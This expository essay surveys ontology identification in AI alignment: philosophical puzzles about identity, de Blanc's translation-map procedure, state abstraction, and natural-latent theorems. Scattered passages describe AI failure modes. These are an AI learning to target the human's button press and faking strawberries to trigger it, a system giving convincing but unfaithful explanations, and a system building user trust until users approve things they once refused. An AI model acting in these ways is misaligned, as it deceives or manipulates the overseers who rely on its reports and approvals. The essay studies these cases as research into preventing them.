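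Parfit could accept the example, since he says that whether a creature is in pain is a real question and not one about words. His dispute with Johnston then depends on whether survival is more like pain or more like a copse. The brain operation gives us good reason to think it is more like a copse, because it is hard to say what else could differ between the two procedures. People who feel sure that they would not survive one of the procedures will probably not be convinced.

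Johnston himself later used an argument from below. Some philosophers hold that a person is a series of stages spread over time, like the frames of a film. Such a series contains many shorter ones, such as all of someone's stages up to yesterday, which Johnston calls personites. He argues that personites would differ from persons only in being part of something longer, a difference that seems too trivial to affect their moral status. But if they did have moral status, someone who promised to meet a friend across a lake would also be making promises to countless personites that end before the friend arrives. He concludes that something is wrong with the theory of stages. Kowalczyk answers with Johnston's own earlier point that being part of a longer series may matter because it determines what is a person. A refined model can thus contain new candidates for an old value, and an agent that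 gave each of them the full value would count one friend many times.

### Chimpanzees and the parts of persons

Persons consist of many parts and abilities, and the rescue principle doesn't specify which of them should inherit their value. Redefining "person" therefore also determines how much chimpanzees matter, since they have empathy and can work out how to reach a goal but lack recursive language, in which phrases can contain further phrases. Arbital compares the question of how much they matter to whether a diamond-making agent should count carbon-14.

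The table applies three possible definitions of "person" to beings that have some of the traits and not others.

| Definition of "person" | Typical adult | Chimpanzee | Newborn baby | Adult who has lost all language after a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has empathy and can plan | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Also has recursive language | yes | no | no | no |
| Has a living human brain | yes | no | yes | yes |

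All three definitions are right about the typical adult. A programmer who made language a requirement in order to exclude chimpanzees would also exclude newborn babies and some stroke patients, perhaps without having thought about them. The agent could use degrees instead, but then it would need a number for how much each being counts. For example, if a chimpanzee counts for more than a twentieth of a human, the agent would save 20 chimpanzees rather than one human if it had to choose.

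Embryos raise a similar problem. Parfit (1973) points out that someone can believe all persons are equally persons without believing there must be a precise moment when an embryo becomes one. Others believe that every embryo either is or isn't a complete person. A description of the embryo's cells would show its development in detail without marking the moment it became a person.

Arbital suggests separating the routine part of the task from the moral part. An agent could first make sure that its new definition includes the clear cases, such as carbon-12 or typical adults, and then ask about unclear ones, such as chimpanzees. This would keep it from settling moral questions by accident. But it would still have to decide how to treat chimpanzees while it waited for an answer, and ignoring them would amount to giving them no value.

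### Whether a good translation exists

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) questions the hope that values will survive refinement largely intact. Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house, using a model that contains everyday objects, people and pets. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't take a list of particles as input.

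People's everyday models treat themselves, other people and "dumb matter" as basic. In such a model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and someone can be selfish just by giving special treatment to the object marked "self". An AI that modelled only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. Wei Dai thinks people avoid the robot's fate by keeping their old model and values and using physics only for particular calculations. He doubts that this clever approach would work in a future where minds have vast numbers of copies or merge.

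A commenter adds that uploading minds to computers would cause trouble for people who want to give everyone's views equal weight. If one voter made 999 copies of herself, they would have to decide whether she now had one vote or a thousand. In *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, Kulveit (2025) worries about the opposite mistake, imposing an old category where it doesn't belong. He argues that AI systems don't need to identify with a single running copy or feel isolated from others, but may come to do so because humans shape them to resemble themselves.

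Wei Dai also asks why anyone should expect a satisfactory translation to exist. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled translation. But evolution put human models of the world together piece by piece, and there may be no principled way to translate them. In that case, nihilism would be a legitimate response. He grants that it may be too early to draw this conclusion.

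One commenter replies that there are instead very many translations that would have the robot collect change as before in familiar surroundings, and that there is a crisis only if one insists that a single translation must be correct. This fits Parfit's cases, where all the definitions of survival agree about ordinary life. But it doesn't fully answer Wei Dai, because choosing among many translations without a reason is the arbitrariness he says people can't accept.

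Another commenter proposes using a translation that people already have. The world produces a person's model of it, and the model produces a value judgement, so the two steps together assign values to the physical world. This is U(φ(x)), with human perception and thought as φ. It works for familiar things, but it would assign a convincing waxwork the value of a person. It also assigns no clear value to merged minds, which nobody has yet had to classify.

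LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* calls loss of faith in God a clear example of such a crisis in humans. Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because the new model is the old one with the number of gods set to zero. The change to the model is indeed small, but how much it disrupts a person's values depends on how many of them came from God. Someone who derived every duty from God's will would lose all of those duties.

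### Whether a scientist can keep a fixed goal

The rescue principle assumes that an agent could keep its values through a scientific revolution if it chose to. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that it probably couldn't. He disputes the view that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. He says that some goals don't correspond to anything coherent in physics, and that an agent with such a goal wouldn't function.

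Gillis thinks humans cope with these crises because they don't have a single fixed set of values. A person's priorities differ somewhat between morning and evening, and people also imagine how others think and absorb some of it. After a disturbing discovery, many slightly different versions of a person work on the problem, and the ones that cope best influence the rest. If this is the only way through such a crisis, any mind that can do science must let its values drift. An AI that insisted on making paperclips would be unable to do the research it needed to become dangerous, and humans could detect and destroy it. Gillis concedes that this is little comfort, because an AI whose values had drifted could still be dangerous.

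Gillis's account of how people cope is plausible, though he offers no experiments to support it. His claim that there is no other way is weaker. An agent could revise its physics to make better predictions and use a translation map to apply its old goal. Even a crude map would be enough to keep it working towards something like that goal. One of Gillis's examples of pioneering science is protein folding. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was trained on a fixed objective, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could. AlphaFold 2 wasn't an agent with plans of its own, so it doesn't refute him, but it shows that this kind of science doesn't require a mind with shifting values.

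### Old words and new distinctions

Gillis expects an agent's goals to change when it learns more. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) sees a danger in goals that stay the same. He argues that an AI system can change the world in ways that split a value into separate ones, even though the word for it stays in use.

Suppose developers train a system to value transparency, by which they mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Transparency could now mean clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the system's goal doesn't specify which. Consent can become ambiguous in a similar way. A system that needs users' approval before it acts may find that trusting users are easier to help, and so build up their trust until they approve things they would once have refused. Their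 explicit approval then no longer shows that they decided freely.

In both examples the rescue principle's default would pass the old value to both halves. An unfaithful explanation would then keep the value it had when people assumed that clear explanations were honest. This is a case for overriding the default, because most people presumably wanted clear explanations in order to learn how the system reasons. The agent could work this out if it knew why its developers valued transparency, but not if it knew only the word and some examples of clear explanations.

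Spizzirri claims that training on new human preferences won't solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong, since he describes both splits in ordinary English, and developers who read his description could ask people to rate faithfulness and clarity separately. The problem is harder before anyone has noticed the split, because raters who can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one will reward both.

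In his view, the trap is closing a specification of values, so that it no longer changes in response to the system it governs. He doesn't object to writing values down. He recommends systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people, and accepts that nobody yet knows whether such systems are possible. They would face a version of his own consent problem. A system that keeps learning its values from its users can influence what those users want, and their later approval would then be poor evidence that it had revised its values correctly.

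## Procedures for finding an old category in a new model

To follow the rescue principle, an agent must know what diamond consists of in its new model. A person could look this up in a textbook, but a program needs a procedure for finding it. De Blanc proposes one that uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states.

### Making two models simulate each other

The procedure works on finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Both the move and the observation can be partly random.

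Two kinds of matrix specify each model. For each action x, the transition matrix Tˣ has a column for every state, listing the probabilities of the possible next states. The output matrix A also has a column for every state, listing the probabilities of the possible observations. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. The two models can have different numbers of states, but they must have the same actions and observations, because these depend on the agent's body, not its theories.

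The procedure looks for two probabilistic maps at once, the translation map φ and a partner ψ (psi) that matches old states to new ones. De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

With a good pair of maps, the agent can use either model to approximate the other's predictions. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ there and translate the result back with ψ. The product ψT₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. Observations are the same in both models, so only the state needs translating, and A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁ψ close to A₀. Computer scientists call this kind of mutual simulation *bisimulation*.

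De Blanc measures closeness by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the cost of using a distribution Q in place of the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over the possible outcomes i.

The divergence is zero only if P and Q are the same. With natural logarithms, using (0.9, 0.1) for a fair coin costs about 0.51, while the opposite mistake costs about 0.37. If Q gives zero probability to something that can happen, the cost is infinite. For a pair of matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The score to minimise is then

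Σ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ), with both sums over the actions x.

The paper's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in its observation terms. These products aren't meaningful, because A₀ produces observations and φ⁻¹ can only translate states. The terms above follow the paper's prose, which compares A₁ with A₀φ and A₀ with A₁φ⁻¹.

### A corridor with a fifth square

De Blanc tries the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

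The search for the maps starts from random values and makes small changes that lower the score. It can get stuck at a result that no small change improves, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best. The columns of this table show how the resulting φ matches each new square to the old ones.

| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
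| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal assigned a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square. Applying it after φ assigns utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 to the five new squares, so the goal carries over exactly.

The end squares are easy to match because the agent can see them. If it had instead valued the second square from the left, the new squares would score 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The category carries over, but membership becomes a matter of degree, with the second square belonging fully and the third about half.

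The old second square was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but in the new corridor these are different squares. The map gives full credit to the square one step from the left and half credit to the one two steps from the right. If the agent had valued the old square for being two steps from an exit on the right, it would now prefer the wrong square. The procedure can't correct for this because it doesn't use any information about why a state was valuable.

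The half credit results from the heavy penalty for ruling out what actually happens. A step left from the new middle square leads to the new second square. To predict this with the old model, the agent matches the middle square to the old third square with probability 0.496. A step left from there leads to the old second square, which ψ matches to the new second square with probability 0.715. The true outcome therefore gets a probability of about 0.355, which gives a penalty of 1.04. If φ matched the middle square entirely to the old second square and ψ stayed the same, the old model would predict the left end with certainty and the penalty would be infinite. The small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is not meaningful, since the mirror image of this solution has exactly the same score.

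Translating a state into the other model and back shows how much information the maps lose. The old second square comes back as itself with probability 0.851, as the old third square with probability 0.134 and as the left end with probability 0.014. The paper gives 0.137 as the probability that the old third square comes back as the left end. This must be an error, because the probabilities for that square would then add up to 1.136. Multiplying the printed matrices gives 0.001 instead, which brings the total to 1.

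De Blanc's description of the round trip as close to perfect in both directions is fair for the old squares, but the new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. It is more likely to come back as the square on its left (0.360) or its right (0.355). The old model's four squares can't represent five distinct positions, so an agent that kept translating its plans through the old model would often lose track of the square it had just discovered.

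### States that behave alike

The procedure has a more serious problem when two old states behave identically but differ in value. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass of the same weight. The agent can't distinguish the two by anything it can do or see, but it assigns the diamond a utility of 1 and the glass 0. It then adopts a finer model in which the box contains either carbon atoms or atoms of silicon and oxygen.

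One map matches the carbon to the diamond and the other atoms to the glass, and another does the reverse. Let S be the matrix that swaps the two old states. Since the two states behave identically, swapping them changes neither T₀ˣ nor A₀. Replacing φ with Sφ and ψ with ψS changes the prediction for the new model to ψST₀ˣSφ, which equals ψT₀ˣφ. The other terms don't change either. Both maps predict perfectly and score 0, so the random starting values determine whether the agent goes on to value diamond or glass. Mixing the two maps would give a worse score, so the search won't settle on a compromise.

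This matters for any goal about things the agent can't observe, such as the happiness of strangers it will never meet. The problem arises because de Blanc requires from the start that the map depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. A chemist would match carbon to diamond at once, because chemists learned about carbon nuclei by studying samples they already called carbon.

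One could therefore object that an agent shouldn't have to search for φ. The evidence that persuades it to adopt a new model will usually also suggest how the two models are related. For example, special relativity gave a formula for combining speeds that agrees with ordinary addition when both speeds are low. An agent that kept such links would have φ as part of its new theory. But it would have to learn physics in a way that recorded them, which a model that only predicts observations need not do.

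### Staircases and ceilings

A correct φ may still give the wrong goal. Suppose an agent wants to reach the far end of a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is the number of its position. It then discovers that there are really 100 positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. With U(φ(x)), positions 90 to 99 all score 9, so the agent can stop at 90, nine positions short of the end. The goal of reaching the end suggests a utility function that increases at every new position instead of every tenth one.

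The formula x/10 would provide a ramp. Its average over each group of ten positions is 0.45 higher than the old score, but subtracting 0.45 corrects this without changing any choice. In general, an agent could consider every new utility function whose averages match the old scores and choose the most plausible one. To judge plausibility, it would need a prior standard, for example that similar states should have similar utilities, that symmetrical states should have equal ones, or that the function should be simple.

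These standards are also preferences, and the designer has to supply them. The old goal may also not cover something entirely new. For example, a robot that avoids gambling with one resource may discover a second, and its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should gamble with that one.

De Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so it can produce intermediate scores, as it did for the middle of the corridor, and could replace some of the abrupt jumps in score with gradual changes. But each new score is an average of old ones, so however good a newly discovered state is, it can't score higher under the translated goal than the best state the agent could already describe. This is harmless for an agent that wants to stand at the end of a corridor, but it would prevent someone who learned of a previously unimaginable pleasure from preferring it to all familiar ones.

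De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He imagines programmers using it before they switch an agent on, to translate one handwritten goal into every model the agent might later adopt. They could then at least inspect the translations for staircases and swapped states.

### State abstraction and rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring rewards, has a related technique called *state abstraction*, which merges detailed states into groups to save computation. Under the strictest rule, the program may merge two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. Researchers also call this bisimulation. According to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), a program that acts optimally loses no performance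 by using the coarsest groups that satisfy the rule as its states.

The rule never merges the box of diamond with the box of glass, because their rewards differ. In the five-square corridor with a reward at the right end, it doesn't merge any squares, because each is a different number of steps from the reward. Looser rules can merge states just because they lead to the same total reward. They could then group a diamond with a gold bar of equal worth, so the categories would reflect the worth of objects rather than their kind.

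Exact matches are rare, so researchers also measure how far apart two situations are. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses distances that often have the form

d = |r − r′| + γ · W(P, P′).

Here r and r′ are the immediate rewards, P and P′ are the probabilities of what happens next, and W is the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn P into P′. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later events less weight. Like de Blanc, Rosas uses probabilistic maps in both directions, but his measure includes rewards, so swapping two states of different value would worsen the score.

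He also proves a limit on the damage from planning in the simplified model. The error in the estimated value of any state is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the program is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures what the simplification leaves out. With a learning error of 0.02, an abstraction error of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.7. Rosas recommends starting with a coarse model and refining it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, because more practice with the coarse model then helps little. In small test problems, programs that followed this rule performed almost optimally while ignoring much of the available detail.

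These methods can't replace de Blanc's, because they assume that every detailed state already has a reward. They then work out which details the program can ignore. An agent that has just refined its physics has a utility function only for the coarse states and needs one for the detailed states.

State abstraction is more useful for checking a proposed answer than for finding one, because someone has to choose a goal before a program can calculate which categories that goal requires. If any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, carbon-12 and carbon-13 bring the same reward and behave almost identically, so the program can nearly always treat them as one category. If only carbon-12 counts, the program has to distinguish them.

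### Models that programmers can read

Programmers could also look for diamond directly in the new model, if they knew how to read it. Arbital suggests restricting an agent's hypotheses to a language whose parts have known meanings but which can still account for any observations. This is a much weaker restriction than AIXI-atomic's, which allowed only worlds of classical atoms.

One possible language is dynamic Bayesian networks, which list variables and specify which earlier variables influence each one, and with what probabilities. A programmer can look in such a network for the causes of a picture, whereas an arbitrary program may have no part that represents a cause. Arbital also describes a hypothetical richer language with objects, causal relations and categories. The simplest good hypothesis in that language might already include diamond as, say, category 803,844.

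Some current agents have partly readable models. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents such an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. At the start, the agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do. It identifies objects in what it sees, infers their types, properties and relations, and describes them in ordinary language. It also writes its theory of how the objects behave as a Python program and tracks its uncertainty about them. A programmer could attach a goal to one of these types, but would have to recheck the goal whenever the agent revised its list of types.

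This approach can fail because a readable language doesn't guarantee readable hypotheses. Arbital notes that a dynamic Bayesian network might represent the world only by simulating some other program, and the diamonds would then be hidden in that program. A Python model could do the same. The restriction helps only if the best explanation the language allows is also a natural one.

One could also require the model to resemble patterns in the agent's observations. A short program can describe dog-shaped patches that move across a video, so a program with a similar structure might describe the dog-shaped things that cause them. This seems more promising for dogs than for carbon atoms, which don't show up in a video as patches.

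### Searching for a description

Once programmers can read the model, they can search it for something that fits a description. Arbital suggests describing a carbon atom in diamond without naming its parts, as a thing made of six smaller things X near six things Y and six things Z, bound through shared Xs to four similar things in a tetrahedron. A program could run the same search after every revision, even if the category's number in the model has changed.

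In ordinary physics, X stands for electrons, and Y and Z stand for protons and neutrons. But carbon-13 has seven neutrons, so the description excludes it. It also excludes a carbon-12 atom next to a carbon-13 atom, because the four neighbours have to be similar. The description therefore matches the strictest of the earlier readings of "carbon", under which the agent preferred a smaller diamond of pure carbon-12. A programmer who wrote it to identify carbon would have split the category without noticing.

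Leaving out the six Zs would make the description include carbon-13 again, but it would still fit material that some people wouldn't call diamond. In lonsdaleite, a mineral found in some meteorites, every carbon atom also has four carbon neighbours in a tetrahedron, but the layers are stacked differently from those in diamond.

A further refinement could make the search fail altogether. In a model whose only nuclear particles are quarks, a carbon-12 nucleus contains 18 up quarks and 18 down quarks. The search would find no group of six unless it could infer that quarks form protons and neutrons in threes. Programmers therefore have to guess how future models will represent carbon, although they hoped the search would do much of that work.

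### The causes of labelled pictures

Programmers who can't describe diamond could show the agent pictures of diamonds and define the goal as whatever causes the pictures. This would only require the agent's model to represent causes. But many things help cause a picture, and it is hard to specify the right one.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates this with an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person places objects in front of a webcam and another presses a button when she sees what looks like a strawberry. A chain of causes runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, the second person's perception of it, her judgement and the button. The programmers mean the strawberry, but the AI receives the signal from the button.

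Concepts closer to the button predict the signal better. Suppose the training set has 1,000 objects. Five are plastic strawberries that fool the person with the button, and one is a scarf that she labels as a strawberry because her hand slips.

| Concept the AI might learn | Labels it predicts correctly | Would a plastic strawberry count? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 994 | no |
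| The person thinks there is a strawberry on the pedestal | 999 | yes |
| Something presses the button | 1,000 | yes |

More data won't correct this, since every new label also comes from the button. Experiments make it worse, because if the AI makes a convincing plastic strawberry to find out whether it counts, she presses the button. The problem may also appear late, since an AI that can't yet model people might learn the intended concept in training, then replace it with one about people's judgements once it can.

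Refining the model makes it harder to identify the diamond as "the cause of the picture". In a coarse model that includes only a diamond and a picture, the phrase clearly refers to the diamond. A finer model also includes the light, the electrons that scatter it, the lens and the sensor, and each is a cause of the picture. Arbital mentions a stranger possibility called "Christiano's hack". If an AI can reason about distant superintelligences, those superintelligences might run so many simulations of it that their computers become the most probable cause of everything it sees.

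Programmers could require the AI to copy the training examples closely, for instance by getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. They could also forbid it from using its model of the person when it learns the concept. However, the AI might still include the person's psychology in an elaborate description of the strawberry itself, since this would improve its predictions. According to Arbital, machine learning might overcome this problem, perhaps by limiting how complicated the concept of a strawberry can be. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes, as a test, building an algorithm that could deceive its own senses or make fake objects, and showing that it still pursues only the real thing.

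An alternative is to model the person's mistakes explicitly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people judge an AI's behaviour by adding up its features, each weighted by how much they like it, but may be wrong about which features are present. If the AI knows what they believe, it can connect their feedback to what they thought they saw.

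In one of the paper's examples, someone rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security flaw. None of her ratings depends on her opinion of such flaws, so the feedback fits both an AI that likes them and one that doesn't. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first flaw. This works only if the AI knows which flaw she missed, and a finer model of the world will often contain things that nobody has noticed.

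Lang and Forré let the AI use different features from the person's, provided that a linear translation turns the AI's features into hers and does the same for what she believes. If the AI counts atoms of carbon-12 and carbon-13 and she thinks only of carbon, the translation adds the two counts. Applied in reverse, it gives an atom of either isotope the value she places on a carbon atom. Such a translation therefore keeps the category by default, and it can't produce a goal that favours carbon-12 unless she already has some feature that distinguishes the isotopes. Experimenters have fitted similar maps to trained networks.

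### Asking about ambiguous cases

If a search finds several candidates for diamond, the agent could treat them as possibilities and maximise an average across them. Arbital recommends that it ask the programmers instead, especially if the candidates call for different plans. This requires the agent to notice that there is more than one candidate.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells an old fable about a neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the ones without tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect sunshine instead. A person looking at the same pictures could have asked which of the two differences mattered.

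Many learning programs can already ask questions, but they usually ask where the boundary of a concept lies. If the tank detector had shown its programmers grey rectangles of various brightness, they would have answered that none were tanks, and it would have concluded that tanks require very bright sunshine. It needed to ask whether brightness was the right concept. Arbital suggests that a program could block the concept it has learned and see whether it can learn a different one from the same examples. It could also generate new examples from its concept and check whether it can tell them apart from the originals. For the tank detector, a generated photograph of a bright, empty field would reveal the mistake.

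Applied to carbon, such a program might find that "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both fit nearly all its samples, and ask which one the programmers meant. But a finer model introduces many distinctions, and only 20 with two values each give more than a million combinations. An agent might ask about wind patterns and altitude for a week, and its programmers might stop answering before it asked whether a person needs a brain. To choose its questions well, the agent has to know roughly what people care about.

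A commenter on the entry expects that a fairly sophisticated AI could predict how people would answer, so the problem is motivating it to ask. Someone points out in reply that programmers can't rely on this ability if the AI is still learning what a "user" is. The commenter agrees that easier inferences would have to support harder ones, and that programmers would need to think carefully about how far to trust the earliest inferences.

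### Extending answers automatically

Programmers can answer questions only about cases they understand. A program might learn from these easy cases and extend the category to harder ones. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an online essay, argues that a program that did this safely would be suspiciously powerful.

The essay considers a program that reads the internal workings of a predictive model and answers a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The program must never output yes when the true answer is no, although it may output no when the true answer is yes. It must also correctly output yes in at least one case that people did not label. If such a program exists, one can add its new answers to the training data, train another model and repeat. As long as each round finds a model with suitable internal workings, the process can stop only when it has answered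 every case.

But some extensions of a category to new cases depend on what people value. If a machine turns a diamond into its mirror image, the owner loses nothing. If it does the same to a dog, every organ will look healthy, but the dog will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. To distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one, the program needs information about what people want from diamonds and dogs. The training data contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where this information would come from.

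The essay doesn't claim a formal proof of impossibility, and its readers found gaps in the argument. One pointed out that a program could make endless progress without learning anything important. For example, a program that recognises essays about astrology could learn to ignore one blank space at the end of an essay, then two, then three. Others objected that the task should never have included ambiguous cases, because a program could leave them unanswered and still choose plans in which the diamond is clearly safe.

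It is also unrealistic to require that the program never wrongly says yes. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a false answer, the chance of having none after 100 rounds would be about 37%. The argument is therefore not a strong reason to give up on extending categories automatically. The dog example does show why a program shouldn't trust its own extensions as much as the original labels. One reader suggested lowering the program's confidence as its extensions get further from those labels.

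### Models with several levels

The procedures described so far require the agent to find the diamond category again after each revision of its model. The agent might avoid this search if it kept its old categories as one level of the model and added the finer description beneath them, because its goal could still refer to the level where diamonds appear.

According to Arbital, nobody has worked out how to assign probabilities in such a model, even with unlimited computing power. The entry suggests starting with two levels and mentions the half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, as a possible test. One level could describe the sum and the other the logic gates that compute it. The agent should be able to fill in only part of the lower level, and it should learn both levels from evidence instead of receiving them from a programmer.

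Rosas's method partly does this, because it describes one task at many levels of detail and limits the error of each description. But it derives the coarse descriptions from a complete, detailed model with rewards. An agent with limited computing power will often have a coarse description and only fragments of the detailed model.

Keeping the upper level also doesn't settle what to do when the levels disagree. In the upper level a stone either is or isn't diamond, while in the new one it might be 60% carbon-13. The agent needs another translation map to link the levels. A permanent upper level could also preserve a mistake. An agent that kept phlogiston in its upper level would go on trying to restore it to metals.

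Arbital nevertheless considers ontology identification one of the problems that developers are more likely to avoid in practice. They can reconnect an AI's goals to its model as it learns if they know its algorithms and can read its changes quickly enough, or if routine changes leave certain levels of the model intact. Theorems about natural latents are meant to show in advance which categories every adequate finer model must preserve, which would leave developers less to check.

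## Theorems on categories that every adequate finer model preserves

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can make identical predictions and still differ completely inside. One model might have a variable for diamond, while another predicts a stone's behaviour equally well without one. Any proof that a category will survive refinement has to overcome this obstacle.

People seem to share many concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. The paper tries to prove which concepts an agent can be sure of finding in any rival model that predicts the same observations.

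### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a stone. The agents agree on the probability of every combination of observations, but each has their own latent variables to explain how the two parts are related. They may disagree about the rest of the world. When a single agent refines its model, Alice represents the agent with its old model and Bob represents it with the new one.

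A latent variable *mediates* between the two parts if it accounts for everything they have to do with each other. Once someone knows the latent Λ (lambda), observing one part gives no further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between two series of rolls, because the first series helps predict the second only by giving information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, since a model whose latent did not would leave part of the relation unexplained.

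A latent is *redundant* if either part alone is enough to work it out. In a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows the frame's colour. A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant.

Real categories usually meet these conditions only approximately. To measure how far a latent is from being redundant, Wentworth and Lorell use *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after someone observes one part:

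H(Λ | X₁) = Σ P(x, λ) · log₂(1 / P(λ | x)), summed over the values x of X₁ and λ of Λ.

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose half the stones in a box are diamonds and half are glass. A perfect test of the left half of a stone leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about whether the stone is diamond or glass, a test that is right 99% of the time leaves about 0.08 bits, and a useless test leaves 1 bit. The error in mediation is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that de Blanc used to compare two models' predictions.

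### Why a natural category survives

The first theorem is that any latent that mediates between two parts determines every latent that is redundant across them. The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the halves of a stone, and the stone can be identified as diamond or glass from either half alone. Suppose also that, given some value of Bob's latent, the probability p that the stone is diamond is strictly between 0 and 1.

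Given that value, the two halves are independent, so the probability that the left half shows diamond and the right half shows glass is p(1 − p). But the halves always agree, so p(1 − p) must be 0, and p is either 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines whether the halves show diamond or glass. This holds whether the latent is a list of quarks or something nobody has thought of yet.

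The second theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee without knowing which latent Bob will use. If her latent is natural, the first theorem already ensures that he can compute it from his. Wentworth and Lorell prove the converse by noting that Bob can always use the left half as his latent. Once someone knows everything about the left half, the right half can't add anything to that knowledge, so the left half mediates between the two. If Alice's latent is computable from every latent Bob could use, it must therefore be computable from the left half alone. By the same argument, it must be computable from the right half alone. Alice's latent is then redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

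A natural category can therefore always be recovered after a refinement that keeps the same predictions about two parts. If Alice's category isn't natural, some equally predictive model lacks it. Suppose her latent records whether the stone is diamond and which atoms in the left half are carbon-13. It mediates between the halves, but the positions of those atoms can't be worked out from the right half. Bob can leave them out of his latent and still explain everything the halves have in common.

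Under the first theorem, a category survives even if it doesn't mediate between two parts and captures only some of what they share, as long as it can be determined from either part alone. This matters for diamonds and persons.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out one approximate case numerically. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

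The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant, because she can calculate it from the first batch and usually guess it from the second. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. From a batch of this size, she can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so she is in serious doubt about the median only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is 0.06, and in that case her uncertainty is about one bit.

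In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that limit is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, a more careful proof lowers the limit to 0.058 bits.

If Carol knew the bias, her actual uncertainty about the median would be lower still, about 0.041 bits, and her best guess would be wrong about 1.3% of the time. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low conditional entropy may not mean a variable is "approximately determined" in other senses, such as there being a rule that predicts it nearly always. For a variable with two values, low conditional entropy does guarantee such a rule, because the chance that the best guess is wrong is never more than half the remaining entropy in bits.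 The limit of 0.12 bits therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 6%.

### Temperature

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. The two parts are the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Each region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Because molecular motion is chaotic, someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in the other.

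De Blanc's agent wanted to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. After adopting quantum physics, it could therefore still compute the temperature from its new latents if the new model made the same predictions about the two regions and explained how they are related.

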